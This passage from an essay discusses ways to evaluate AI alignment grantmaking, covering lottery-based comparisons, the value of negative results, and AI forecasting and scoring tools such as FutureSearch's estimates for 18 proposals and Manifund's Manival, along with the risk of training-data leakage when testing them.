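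Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed more proposals than the money covered. If the organizers had drawn the 33 winners by lottery from the endorsed proposals, any later difference between the funded and unfunded applicants would have come from the money or from luck. Even then, a comparison of groups this small could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more, for example in the share still doing alignment research a year later. Organizers could combine several rounds to detect smaller differences.

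Comparing near misses with grants that barely passed the bar is also little help in judging a fund's best grants. It measures the effect of the fund having slightly more or less money, and the proposals that most excited the managers had no close matches among the rejected ones.

### Giving credit for failures

Richardson wrote that the first Timaeus grant would have succeeded if it had established whether the research agenda was worth pursuing. By that definition, a clear no would also have been a success. Under Sempere's categories, a project that disproved its own idea would be "not successful", the same as one that produced nothing.

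The value of a negative result depends on what people would otherwise have done. If a $25,000 trial stops a funder that had a 20% chance of spending $250,000 on the same idea, it saves

0.20 × $250,000 = $50,000

on average, twice what it cost. It saves nothing if nobody hears about it. Researchers have little reason to write up a failure when they are busy applying for their next grant, so funders may have to pay for the extra week or hold back part of the money until the report arrives.

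Anyone can claim that a failed project taught somebody something. A funder can guard against this by asking at the start what result would count against the idea. If the researcher can't name one, as may happen with a broad theoretical research program, the funder should not expect a failure to be informative.

### Forecasting what a donation would change

FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, has tried to estimate the effect of grants before they are made. In the company's *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an employee describes running the tool on 18 open proposals. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance of a specific outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The outcome had to be a public, costly action by an outsider who relied on the project's new work, such as an AI company using its tools in an official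 safety test. The tool averaged 78 searches per proposal.

FutureSearch sorted the proposals by how much full funding would raise the chance. The last column shows that gain divided by the amount requested.

| Proposal | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Abram Demski's theory of trust between agents | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 points |
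| Thane Ruthenis's world-models | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 6.5 points |
| ControlAI, a campaign group | $1m | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |
| Forethought | $2.9m | 12% | 21% | 0.3 points |

ControlAI had the largest total gain, but the small proposals gained more per dollar. FutureSearch warns that its ranking does not measure the proposals' worth, because the outcomes differ in importance. ControlAI's outcome was 250 politicians signing its statements, while Ruthenis's was one recognized organization or researcher adopting his work.

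The low figure for Timaeus makes sense because its request dated from 2024, and FutureSearch noted that it was no longer short of money after the merger. A donor who relied only on Timaeus's record would have missed this. For Ruthenis, the first $50,000 accounts for eight of the thirteen points, which fits the idea that early money matters most. Even in the "nothing" column, he had the roughly $52,000 he had already raised on Manifund, and other donors could still give.

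Adoption by outsiders is a better test than money raised, but it still favors work that institutions can recognize by 2028, so a correct theory that people ignore until 2035 would count as a failure.

Nobody can yet say how accurate these forecasts are. Even in 2029, each project will have received only one amount of money, so no single project can show whether its predicted gain was right. Checking the predictions would require many forecasts and, ideally, choosing some grantees at random.

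Manifund built an earlier tool, Manival, that scores proposals by criteria the user chooses. It can also imitate a particular grantmaker, though Manifund cautioned that the simulated scores might differ from the real person's. A perfect imitation would repeat that person's mistakes, so agreement with experts is a weak test of whether the scores predict results.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a similar difficulty. The organization used AI to rank all its applications against one another and then designed a test using past data, but it acknowledged that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist.

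Testing such tools on old alignment grants can also overstate how good their judgment is, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. For example, the data for a model trained in 2026 may show that Timaeus, a 2023 grantee, became part of a $160m organization. A fair test would use a model whose training ended before the grants were made, or proposals whose outcomes are still unknown. Manifund's FundingBench, which its name suggests is a benchmark for AI grantmakers, would have to solve this problem, but Manifund does not appear to have published results from it by December 2026.
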